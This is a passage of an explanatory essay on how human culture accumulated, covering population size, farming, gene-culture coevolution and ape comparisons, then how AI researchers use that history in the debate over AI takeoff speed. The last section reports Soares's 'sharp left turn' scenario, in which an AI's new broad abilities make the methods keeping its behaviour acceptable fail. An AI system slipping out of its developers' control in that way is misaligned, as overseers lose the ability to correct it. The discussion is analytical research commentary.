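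Comparisons between living or recent societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, and two of them supported population size. One was Kline and Boyd's 2010 study of 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania, where larger populations had more complex toolkits. The other also concerned food producers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) also found richer and more complex toolkits in the larger of 40 farming and herding groups. Vaesen and colleagues warn that larger societies also have more specialists, who can practise one difficult craft for years, and the supportive studies did not separate this from the effect of population size.

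The other six tests found no effect of population size. In four of them, complexity was linked only to environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that risk also predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does in several surveys of hunter-gatherers. This matters because everyone was a hunter-gatherer until about 11,000 years ago.

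Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted only each group's own members, while the model concerns everyone who shares information. A small group that trades and marries with its neighbours belongs to a much larger pool of learners. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers measure contact only after a small group turns out to have complex tools, they can explain away any result. A fair test would need to estimate the size of the pool first.

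Researchers can control how much contact people have in laboratory experiments. Henrich and colleagues cite a study of group size by Derex and colleagues (2013), and say that some experiments have reproduced the loss of skills in small groups. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* covers studies in which people passed on designs for things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements accumulated more readily when people could teach or talk to each other, and in larger or partly connected groups. Designs could improve even if people did not understand why they worked, provided they copied the successful ones.

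However, Fay and colleagues reported experimental evidence in 2019 that a larger population can hold accumulation back. Martens suggested that their larger groups would have done better if learners had been able to favour prestigious people. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) accept this as plausible but note that their experiment did not test it.

Part of the disagreement is over what complexity means. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, point out that different models measure complexity by how useful a skill is, how hard the skill is to copy or how many parts it has. A population could lose a tool with many parts but keep a song that takes longer to learn.

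Population size probably affects culture under some conditions, since the mechanism is simple and several experiments have produced the effect. But the field evidence is too inconsistent to make population size the default explanation for changes 50,000 or 100,000 years ago, especially since estimates of ancient populations are so uncertain.

### Farming and the last 12,000 years

The evidence for culture is much stronger in the most recent period. The independent origins of farming fell within a few thousand years of each other. The dates are approximate, and archaeologists are still revising them.

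| Region | Some early crops | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent | Wheat, barley | 11,000 |
| China | Rice, millet | 10,000–8,000 |
| Mexico | Squash, maize | 10,000–9,000 |
| New Guinea | Taro, bananas | 7,000 |
| Eastern North America | Sunflower, goosefoot | 5,000–4,000 |

The ancestors of the first farmers in New Guinea and Mexico had lived apart for roughly 40,000 years. A single new mutation could not have appeared just before 11,000 years ago and reached all these regions in time. Far more likely, all these populations already had the ability to farm, and something else changed.

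Climate is the obvious candidate, because it changed everywhere at once. Ice cores show that temperatures swung sharply during the last ice age, sometimes within decades, and that the air held about 30% less carbon dioxide than when farming began. Plants grew more slowly, and a crop that suited one generation might have failed the next. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argued in 2001 that these conditions made farming impossible. They thought that once the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago, competition between groups made the spread of farming almost inevitable, because farmers could feed more people on the same land.

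Environmental risk may encourage foragers to carry more elaborate tools, but it is a limited explanation for the growth of human repertoires, which was fastest during an unusually stable period.

Farming then allowed population growth and invention to reinforce each other. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that large populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose knowledge by chance. If some inventions also increase the food supply, the population grows and produces more inventions. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models this process for several populations that exchange migrants. In the model, migrants bring skills that people can combine with local ones, and small differences in population size have disproportionately large effects on the repertoire of skills.

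The economist Michael Kremer put the argument into a simple form in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has some chance of a useful idea, everyone can use an idea once it exists, and technology limits how many people can live. If technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population, the population P grows as:

dP/dt = k × P²

where k is a constant. A population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is faster than exponential growth.

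| Period | World population, rounded | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 to 2,000 years ago | 5 million to 200 million | 1,900 years |
| 2,000 years ago to 1800 | 200 million to 1 billion | 800 years |
| 1800 to 2022 | 1 billion to 8 billion | 74 years |

The early figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but growth clearly accelerated. The acceleration did not follow the formula exactly. Between the first two periods, the typical population rose about 14-fold, but the growth rate rose only 2.4-fold. Growth has also slowed since it peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, because people have fewer children as they become richer.

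Kremer tested whether larger populations invent more by comparing regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age. He needed this comparison because accelerating growth could also occur if inventions increased the population but a larger population did not produce more inventions. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the largest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This fits his theory, but he compared very few cases. The regions also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate, and the Tasmanian evidence is open to the objections above.

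Whatever the exact role of population, genes can't have contributed much to the most recent growth. World population increased eightfold between 1800 and 2022, in only about eight generations.

### Why it took so long

Part of the delay of nearly 290,000 years between the first *Homo sapiens* fossils and farming may need no special cause. In Kremer's formula, population is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, at a date close to the present. If 5 million people were alive 12,000 years ago, the formula gives about 200,000 people 300,000 years ago, which is 25 times as long ago. The population would have doubled fewer than five times in between, and archaeologists would see almost no change.

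The real history was less orderly. Southern African traditions such as the Still Bay appeared and vanished, and some populations shrank for thousands of years. *The Acheulean handaxe* describes the much faster cultural change after handaxes disappeared, about 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, as hard to explain if people had learned both handaxes and the later tools from each other. Kremer's formula can explain why a self-reinforcing process grows slowly at first once it has begun, but not when people started copying each other accurately enough for skills to accumulate.

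Climate cannot account for the whole delay either. The world was about as warm as it is now from roughly 129,000 to 116,000 years ago, which is longer than farming has existed. People with largely modern skeletons lived in Africa, and some reached the Near East during or soon after this period, but archaeologists have found no sign that any of them farmed. They must have lacked something that people had by 11,000 years ago. It could have been knowledge of plants, storage and tools, or enough people in contact with each other, or some ability to learn. A missing ability to learn is the hardest to reconcile with the genetic evidence, because the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoe-San had probably separated from everyone else by the time of this warm period, and the Khoe-San learn to farm as readily as anyone.

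## Dividing the credit between genes and culture

The first farmers had probably inherited much the same abilities as foragers who never farmed, so the difference between them was cultural. But a chimpanzee raised on a farm won't learn to be a farmer, because chimpanzees differ genetically from humans. These explanations don't conflict, since one is about differences between human groups and the other is about differences between species. The claim that culture drove the rise in human achievement can mean that culture was what changed when achievement rose, or that culture would have produced the rise in any species. The first can be true even if the second is false.

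### Four combinations of genes and culture

Suppose researchers could combine ape or human genes with ape or human culture and count the skills each group acquired. The group with human genes but ape culture would have to start without any language, tools or teaching passed down from earlier people.

| | Ape culture (for people, no inherited culture) | Human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Ape genes | 10 skills | 30 skills |
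| Human genes | 20 skills | 10,000 skills |

Human genes alone add 10 skills to the apes' total, and human culture alone adds 20. If the two effects added up, people with both would have 40 skills. The other 9,960 exist only because genes and culture occur together.

How much credit genes and culture each get depends on which we change first. If we start with ape genes and ape culture and change the genes first, genes account for 0.1% of the total gain and culture for 99.9%. If we change the culture first, culture accounts for 0.2% and genes for 99.8%. Averaging the two results gives each about half, but it would do the same for any two factors that have almost no effect separately and a large effect together. Comparing ratios doesn't help divide the credit either. Genes alone double the number of skills and culture alone triples it, so multiplying the ratios predicts a sixfold rise, but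 changing both produces a thousandfold rise.

Percentage shares therefore have no meaning here, but the timing of each change still does. Suppose human genes were in place 300,000 years ago and nearly all the culture accumulated in the last 100,000 years. Culture then explains why the repertoire grew when it did, although the growth also required the genes. If instead the last necessary mutation spread 50,000 years ago, among people whose culture already offered much to learn, the recent change would be genetic, even though the table would be the same.

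Pope's account is best read as a claim about timing. Real history was also messier than either example, because genes and culture both changed many times, by small amounts.

### Apes with human culture, and people without it

People have raised a few apes at home, taught them signs or other symbols, or trained them to copy actions on command. Researchers call these apes "enculturated". They are the closest real example of ape genes combined with human culture, though nobody has kept a whole community of apes this way for generations.

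*What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reviews how well enculturated apes copy what they see. In one experiment, apes and toddlers watched someone perform a simple action on an object, such as spinning it. Enculturated apes copied many of the familiar actions, while the other apes failed at most of them. Children aged 30 months were almost twice as accurate as the enculturated apes, although the apes did better at brushing foam on the floor and wiping it with a squeegee. The experiment included only three enculturated apes and three others, according to *Evaluating the influence of action- and subject-specific factors on chimpanzee action copying* (2021).

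Chantek, an orangutan who had learned signs, was 67% to 100% accurate at copying familiar movements, such as touching a part of his body. But Subiaul found that apes did much worse than children when an action was new, involved no object or was one they couldn't see themselves perform. Because these apes had human company and often months of training in imitation, he concludes that a lack of experience cannot explain the whole difference.

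Upbringing still matters a great deal. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make* (2023) describes an earlier test in which none of eleven chimpanzees made or used sharp stone flakes, even after experimenters gave them ready-made ones. The apes that succeeded in other studies had seen human demonstrations, received training or grown up among people. Human culture therefore gives apes some skills they would otherwise lack, but none has come close to an adult human's repertoire.

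Nobody could ethically create the opposite case, human genes without inherited culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills, but this is only a prediction. The European explorers who died where local people lived well are weaker evidence, because they lacked only local knowledge and still had language, clothes and metal tools.

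Deaf children in Nicaragua came closer to growing up without an inherited language. In the late 1970s and 1980s, new schools brought together children who had mostly used improvised gestures at home. The children created a sign language, and younger pupils made it richer. Children evidently contribute a good deal to language themselves. But these children had families, tools and one another, and they needed a community to build the language.

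### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues made the best-known comparison of young children with apes. They gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks tested memory for places, judgement of quantity and understanding of causes. The social tasks tested learning from a demonstration, communication and "theory of mind", which is understanding what others see, want or believe. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

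| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children were far ahead only on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in culture, which children then use to acquire everything else. They acknowledge that humans may instead be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. This would explain why the children also did better on physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward.

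The part of the test on learning from a demonstration had only three trials, but it accounts for about two-thirds of the 38-point social gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the gap would be 20 points.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that comparisons like this cannot isolate evolved differences, because the groups also differed in setting, preparation, recruitment, procedure and age. The apes in Herrmann's study were 3 to 21 years old and lived in sanctuaries or a care centre. The children came from ordinary homes and had spent their lives following human gestures, a skill several of the tasks required. In an earlier study, two apes raised among people did about as well as children at using pointing to find hidden objects.

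Small differences in procedure can also make species appear to differ. In one experiment, about half of the one-year-olds pointed at toys from where they were, while every ape first moved as close as possible to the food. But the toys were less than 2 metres away, while the food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and colleagues placed food about as far away as the children's toys had been, about half of 166 chimpanzees signalled without moving closer.

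Herrmann and colleagues reply to some of these concerns. The apes were bolder than the children, and their boldness did not predict their social scores, so fear of the test probably doesn't explain the gap. This doesn't answer the objection about upbringing, because the children had already spent two and a half years in human culture and about a year using language. The study compares children who have both human genes and human culture with apes that have ape genes and limited human contact, so it cannot separate the effects of genes from those of culture.

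The equal physical scores are also limited evidence that apes and children reason equally well about the physical world. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes. If the tests barely distinguish monkeys from apes, they could easily miss a real difference between apes and children.

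### Do other animals accumulate culture?

If other animals can build on skills passed down to them, the human advantage is more likely one of degree. Much of the argument about apes concerns the "zone of latent solutions", the range of skills that members of a species can each work out alone. Some researchers think apes never get beyond this range. In their view, apes may learn from others where to look or what to use, but each ape works out the technique for itself.

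van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get food from a box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put in the ball and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the technique, each after seeing it work at least nine times, and the skill spread along the lines of who had watched whom.

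Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in insects. The bees were given a box in which they had to push one tab aside before a second tab would uncover sugar water. In colonies without a trained bee, none opened the box in up to 24 days. When untrained bees foraged beside a trained one, 5 of 15 learned to open it.

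These experiments are good evidence that animals can learn things from each other they are unlikely to discover alone. They do not demonstrate accumulation, because people designed the solutions and trained the first animals, and no later animal had to improve on the technique. Chimpanzees might also have solved the box themselves if given years instead of months. The bee results make it especially hard to argue that this kind of learning is enough for human culture, or that it needs a large brain.

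Other studies found improvement over time, but in simpler behaviour. When researchers kept replacing one bird in a pair of homing pigeons, the pairs found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or lone birds. Bridges and colleagues point out that a single pigeon might have found the same routes. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* (2025) describes bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over generations they travelled further and became better at reaching fresh grass. The paper calls the evidence for cumulative culture in animals tentative.

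Japanese macaques are the most familiar example. In 1953, a young female called Imo began washing the sand off sweet potatoes in a stream. Others later washed their potatoes in the sea between bites, and some dug pools where thieves could not see them. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* (2026) cites a review of 50 years of this behaviour, which concluded that it was a simple form of cumulative culture.

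Whether other animals have cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. Several species probably have it if any inherited improvement counts, but none of these cases clearly qualifies if the result must also exceed what one animal could work out alone. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) recalls the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers require proof that apes learned a tradition by imitation or teaching, but assume it in humans. The complaint is fair, but applying the same standard to both would still leave a very large gap between them. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for more than 4,000 years, and the technique still has only the two steps that Paige counted.

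### When genes and culture change each other

Genes and culture can also alter each other, a process called gene–culture coevolution. The clearest example is the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Young mammals make lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, and most stop making it after weaning. About a third of human adults keep making it, mainly because they descend from populations that kept animals for milk.

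People first began to use milk, which was a cultural change. Mutations that kept lactase production going into adulthood then spread because they gave their carriers an advantage. As more adults could drink fresh milk, dairy herds became more valuable, which encouraged more dairying and therefore further selection for those mutations.

This case has the same structure as the invented example. The mutation is of little use without milk, and people without it benefit less from fresh milk, though they can eat cheese and yoghurt, which contain less of the sugar. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of milk drinking is genetic, but we know the order of events. Residues in old pots and DNA from old bones show that Europeans used milk for thousands of years before the mutation became common. Different mutations with the same effect also spread among herders in Europe, East Africa and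 Arabia, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The evidence for cooking is much weaker. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooked food provided more energy for less chewing and digestion. Selection could then have favoured smaller teeth and guts and allowed larger brains, until hominins came to depend on fire. The idea is plausible, but teeth became smaller and brains larger in early *Homo erectus*, nearly 2 million years ago, and archaeologists have little firm evidence of fire before about a million years ago. Early fires may have left no trace, or better raw food may have caused the changes instead. Every living people cooks, so researchers can't compare them with a population that doesn't.

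Language probably coevolved with genes too. Once a group had useful words, children who learned them quickly would have had an advantage, and a population of better learners could have kept a richer language going. Languages would also have changed to suit their learners, because words and rules that children find hard tend to disappear. But researchers can't tell whether a genetic change made the first language possible or came afterwards and improved on it, because they have neither a firm date for the first language nor a set of dated genes to compare with it.

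### Is imitation inherited or learned?

Coevolution usually assumes that selection gave people special mental equipment for learning from each other. Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, propose instead that culture produced much of that equipment. They accept that genetic change gave hominins larger brains, longer childhoods, better working memory and more self-control. But they think that people learn to imitate and to understand other minds much as they learn to read. Heyes calls these learned abilities "cognitive gadgets". In their account, culture became cumulative in five steps:

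1. Children learned useful skills from their parents. Families with better skills had more surviving children, so the skills slowly spread.
2. Children also picked up their parents' habits of attention, such as which adults to watch for which task.
3. From about 700,000 years ago, people could follow deliberate rules, such as learning from whoever made the most symmetrical tools.
4. Skilled people then attracted many learners, so an improvement could spread within one generation.
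5. Imitation and other ways of learning improved in the same way, partly because families moved to groups whose members were good at them.

The first step may be happening in dolphins. In Shark Bay, Australia, some dolphins wear sponges on their beaks to search the sea floor, a technique that daughters learn from their mothers. Mothers who do this have more offspring than others. The date in the third step is a conjecture based partly on brain scans of modern people, which suggest that making late handaxes relies on working memory.

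Birch and Heyes have better evidence about children today. A large study found no sign that newborns copy facial expressions, although a well-known study from the 1970s had seemed to show that they do. Babies become good at imitation slowly, helped by mirrors and by adults who copy them. Children's understanding of other minds depends on how adults talk to them about thoughts and feelings. Nicaraguan signers who had learned the early form of their language, which had few signs for mental states, did worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. They improved once they had learned more of these signs.

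Reading uses specialised brain areas and has its own disorder, dyslexia, yet nobody thinks people evolved to read. Specialised brain areas for understanding other minds therefore don't prove that the ability is innate. Birch and Heyes are less sure about language, because many linguists still think children could not learn grammar from what they hear without inherited help.

Michael Tomasello and Claudio Tennie, psychologists who study apes and children, take the opposite view. They argue that imitation is an inherited adaptation, because a learner has to turn a movement they see into one they make. A rare adaptation would explain why cumulative culture is rare. Subiaul agrees that humans have evolved special mechanisms for imitation, because apes still copy new gestures poorly even after so much training.

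However, the ape evidence isn't decisive. Birch and Heyes also expect apes to fall short, because apes lack the general improvements in memory and self-control. The evidence from children isn't decisive either, since an inherited ability can still need practice to develop. Birds that inherit a readiness to learn song, for example, still have to hear it.

Sterelny's objection to the emphasis on exact copying applies here too. Sterelny and Hiscock cite a new analysis of an experiment in which children saw an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her head. The children lifted the lamp to their heads instead of bending down to it as she had. They copied the goal of touching the lamp with the head, but not the exact movement.

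If Birch and Heyes are right, Pope's account becomes easier to defend, because gradual improvement in general abilities would have been enough, without a genetic step in imitation or in understanding other minds. But culture would then have given people ways of learning as well as knowledge.

### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, made two criticisms of Pope's history, the first about why culture began to accumulate. Pope's account implies that the huge gain from passing on learned information went unused until hominins could do it. Kulveit replies that passing information to offspring is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved. Animals teach or imitate, pass on microbes and hormones, and leave their offspring altered surroundings such as beaver dams.

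Monkeys also have mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees the same action. These make up about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey brain, which Kulveit considers ample capacity for copying parents. If that capacity existed, it is odd that selection left such a large gain unused. He thinks it more likely that our ancestors already passed on as much as was worthwhile, until something else made learning more valuable. That could have been fire, symbols, easier cooperation, or ideas that reached more than one new person on average and so kept spreading. Selection would then have improved people's ability to learn.

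His second criticism is that the evidence for the original cause may be gone. For roughly 10,000 generations, genes evolved in people whose survival depended on culture. Selection could have exaggerated any trait that helped them use that culture. So even if human children absorb far more from others than young chimpanzees do, we can't infer that this difference started the process. Kulveit compares this to explaining dogs by looking at chihuahuas. Chihuahuas differ greatly from modern wolves, but it would be wrong to conclude that their ancestors became dogs because they were already unusually loyal and harmless.

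He adds that our ancestors may already have had the capacity for culture before it began. He imagines a world in which repeating one exact 128-bit sequence works as a spell and gives them a 50% advantage. They could have had more than enough ability to copy the sequence but never have come across it. Culture could then have started abruptly once someone found it, with no change in the brain.

The argument from mirror neurons is weak. A brain cell that responds to a familiar action does not necessarily help an animal copy a new one, and monkeys with these cells have not built up a large culture. One commenter also objected that none of the channels Kulveit lists could pass on much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. Kulveit answered that this would support his argument, because language is the kind of innovation that could have begun suddenly. Language may have begun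 that way, but his answer doesn't show that it did.

His point about lost evidence is much stronger, and it applies to Herrmann's results. Even if the children's lead in social learning is entirely inherited, selection may have produced most of it after culture became important. The same objection weakens any rival account that treats a special feature of living people, such as grammar, as the first cause.

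But selection cannot erase dated evidence. Milk drinking and adult lactase tend to occur together in living people, but from that alone it would be hard to tell which came first. Old pots and ancient DNA showed the order. The early-split argument also still holds, because it only gives the latest date by which a shared ability could have appeared and doesn't depend on that ability having started anything.

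### What could still separate the accounts

To find out what came first, researchers need evidence about the order of events, or experiments that recreate the starting conditions.

| Evidence | If better learning came first | If culture came first |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic variants that help people learn from others | Spread before tools became hard to learn | Spread afterwards |
| Length of childhood, from growth lines in fossil teeth | Increased before tools became hard to learn | Increased afterwards |
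| Ape groups that receive a useful skill to build on | Soon stop improving it | Keep improving it |

The genetic test would be the most direct, but nobody has identified suitable variants. Researchers would have to show that the variants specifically affect learning from other people, and then date their spread. Finding only variants that improve memory and attention in general would favour Birch and Heyes. Neanderthal genomes could help with the dating, as they did for *FOXP2*.

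Fossil teeth are easier to study, but a longer childhood could have evolved for other reasons, such as the demands of growing a large brain. Herrmann and colleagues note that the brains of *Homo erectus* seem to have grown in a pattern closer to that of chimpanzee brains, and that archaeologists see few regional traditions from that time. They infer that the crucial social skills evolved later. The two changes could also have alternated, with a little more culture favouring slightly better learners, who then added to the culture. Fossils and tools would then have to be dated very closely to show which change came first at any point.

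Experiments with apes avoid the problem of dating. Researchers could teach a group of chimpanzees a technique that had room for several improvements, then watch for decades as young animals replaced old ones. If the group didn't improve the technique, the result would be hard to interpret, since living chimpanzees are not our ancestors and the task might not suit them. But if the group kept building on it, a lack of inherited ability could not be the only reason chimpanzee culture has stayed so limited.

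## What has been inferred about sudden gains in artificial intelligence

If a small change in the brain made human achievement rise suddenly, a small change in the design of an AI system might have a similar effect. AI researchers have argued about this for more than a decade. Some take human evolution as a warning that AI could go from modest to overwhelming ability with little notice, while others think it has almost no bearing on AI.

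"Takeoff" is the period in which AI rises from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "sharp left turn" is a narrower idea from a 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, quotes the essay in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Soares expects that an AI system will at some point master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training in each, and that the methods that had kept its behaviour acceptable will then fail. He bases this on human history. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to have children, but once people could reason well enough, they invented contraception. Soares's predictions of a sudden gain in ability and a loss of control are separate claims, and most of the dispute over human evolution concerns the gain.

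### Yudkowsky: a few genes, a wide gain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, has made the best-known argument for sudden gains. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the human brain at about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's (average volumes make it closer to three) but thought that most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, he reasoned, evolution would have reached us much sooner. He developed the point when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff:

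1. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added fairly few between our chimpanzee-like ancestors and us.
2. People became competent in many fields for which selection had never prepared them, such as nuclear engineering.
3. A small change to the design of a mind can therefore bring a large gain in many fields at once.
4. AI developers could come across such a change, so AI could also improve suddenly.

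Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. No ape can drive a car, even with ten times as many accidents as a person.

The comparison mixes genes with culture. A person who grew up without any knowledge passed down from others couldn't drive a car either. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by saying that building a nuclear plant also took new ways of thinking that required no new brain. *New report*, his outline of the 2013 work, lists as a separate question how to divide the credit for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. "Fairly few" genes is also a loose description of what selection did over some 240,000 generations.

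If the gain came mostly from culture, a weaker version of the argument still holds. A slight improvement in learning could have carried a population past the point where skills begin to accumulate, and an AI system might have a similar threshold. If the gain required many genetic changes, evolution would not be an example of a small change with wide effects, and Yudkowsky would have to rely on examples from technology. The first nuclear reactor, for instance, was almost complete an hour before it could sustain a chain reaction.

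The economist Robin Hanson instead sees the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. They began with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. In 2008 he suggested that another speed-up could make the economy double every week to every month. Yudkowsky objected that such growth curves depend on how fast people think, so they could not stay the same if machines did the research. Hanson's argument works only if the past speed-ups were distinct shifts from one growth rate to another. If growth accelerated continuously, as in Kremer's formula, the past would still show that growth can speed up, but it would give no basis for predicting the size of the next jump.

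### Christiano: selection did not favour technology

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, expects AI to improve more gradually. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly weaker AI system before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The weaker system would already change the world a great deal.

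Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because our closest living relatives have no technology to speak of. Christiano explains the difference as follows:

1. When selection favours a trait, that trait changes gradually, but other traits can change very fast.
2. Natural selection favoured having more surviving children. It did not favour inventing technology or passing on knowledge for its own sake, and an individual who passes on knowledge gains little from doing so.
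3. AI developers select directly for usefulness.
4. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise more gradually than that of our ancestors did.

On this view, chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because selection never favoured it, so their example doesn't show that usefulness is hard to reach by small steps.

Yudkowsky replied that a difference in circumstances alone does not justify expecting a smooth curve. He argued that Christiano would need to show how much benefit each improvement in hominin brains brought, and how much the same improvements would have brought if someone had selected for usefulness. Yudkowsky also doubts that more useful AI would have proportionally more impact. If designing a vaccine already takes only a day, an AI system that does it in an hour saves little time, because trials and approval take far longer. Impact could stay small until a system was capable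 enough to get around such obstacles.

Christiano's account requires that selection did not favour cultural ability for most of hominin history, which is plausible for early hominins but doubtful for later ones. If stone tools became too complex for one person to invent by about 600,000 years ago, quick learners probably left more children for the next 22,000 generations, yet the stock of skills grew slowly for most of that time. Christiano could answer that selection for learning existing skills is not selection for inventing new ones. But if his premise is wrong, his explanation of the human case fails, leaving only his general argument that slightly worse versions come first.

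### Ngo: could apes have evolved culture easily?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo reduced Christiano's reply to two questions, whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep finding all the simple changes that would make AI much more powerful. Christiano's reply works best if both answers are yes.

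Ngo gave the first question a 50% chance of a yes and the second 30%. A commenter multiplied the two to get 15% and concluded that Ngo should be about 85% confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting sudden gains, because each extra layer of argument made him less sure that he was asking the right question.

He considered three reasons why other animals lack rich culture. The percentages are his rough chances that each is the most important.

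| Explanation | Chance | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until a species copies accurately or lives in large groups | 40% | Sudden gains |
| Culture would have been useful, but selection on individuals did not favour it | 45% | More gradual gains |
| Cultural skills are complex and depend on other abilities | 15% | Sudden gains |

To make the first question more precise, Ngo imagined selecting chimpanzees for cultural ability for about 100,000 years, or 4,000 chimpanzee generations. That is plenty of time for selection to act on existing differences among the animals, but probably too little if the change depends on one or two particular new mutations. Nobody knows which kind of change apes would need, so Ngo's 50% is a fair summary of the evidence.

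One commenter thought it misleading to say that evolution had overlooked culture. Someone who has studied physics for years may later learn abstract algebra very quickly, the commenter argued, and this progress would look sudden only because the person had not been trying to learn algebra before. Ngo answered that culture eventually helps survival and reproduction a great deal, so it makes little difference whether we say that evolution did not select for culture or that it selected badly for fitness.

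On the second question, he pointed out that AI researchers largely neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of them in 1969. Computers become faster while an idea is neglected, so the idea can have a larger effect when it is rediscovered than it would have had earlier.

Ngo's conclusion is conditional, so answering no to one of the questions wouldn't refute it. If culture could have evolved easily, we can infer little from the human jump about AI that developers improve on purpose. If it couldn't, even developers who aim directly at usefulness may find abrupt gains hard to avoid. Christiano's reply could also fail on the second question alone, whatever biologists discover about apes.

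### Pope: AI training has no such barrier

Pope rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Human achievement jumped because people found a way to pass on what they had learned, when almost all of it had previously died with each generation.
2. AI training has no comparable barrier, and so no comparable store of wasted learning to release.
3. The human jump is therefore no evidence that AI will make one.

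An AI company would match the situation of most animals only if it trained millions of small models, deleted each one and kept only a slight change to the design each time. Pope points out that companies instead put most of their computing power into one large model. They usually start each new model from scratch, but use far more computing power than they did for the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest.

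Some researchers have tried two-level training, in which a system learns quickly while a slower process adjusts how it learns. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing for the fast learning as for the slow adjustment, and later work achieved about the same results with almost none of the fast learning. By comparison, Pope estimated that humans had about a billion steps of learning for each step of selection.

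He still thinks AI could improve very fast. AI systems could help design their successors, or look for new data that makes them more capable. But he expects a smaller relative jump than culture produced, and thinks researchers could study both processes in existing systems before they became dangerous.

If a genetic step caused the human jump, Pope's first premise is false and he can no longer set the human case aside. His description of AI training could still be right and could still be a reason to expect gradual progress. The premise also has a weakness if the step was cultural. Hominins were probably passing on difficult skills hundreds of thousands of years before the fastest growth, so removing the barrier to passing on skills cannot have been enough to cause an immediate jump.

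### Kulveit and Mowshowitz reply

Kulveit's main reply is that Pope claims to understand how culture began when nobody does. If it began with a lucky discovery, or if later selection has hidden the original cause, researchers can't rule out a similar event in AI. This argument depends only on uncertainty about what happened. It would fail if evidence showed that the transition was gradual and why, but not if Kulveit were wrong about mirror neurons or any other detail of the history.

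He also disputed Pope's account of AI. In 2023, he noted, GPT-4 retained nothing in one conversation of what a person had taught it in the previous one. Another commenter argued that a model needed many examples before it could use a new theorem freely, whereas a mathematician needed only one explanation. Others replied that people also forget what they have read once, and that models could make good use of new information within a conversation. If useful learning is still lost in this way, AI has a barrier of its own, and removing it could bring a sudden gain.

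The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in 2023 that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from history, because no two cases have exactly the same causes. He argued that if civilisation had developed by steady gains over millions of years, people would take that as evidence for gradual progress in AI, so the jump that did happen must be at least weak evidence against it. He also thought that AI systems improving their successors would closely resemble people teaching the next generation.

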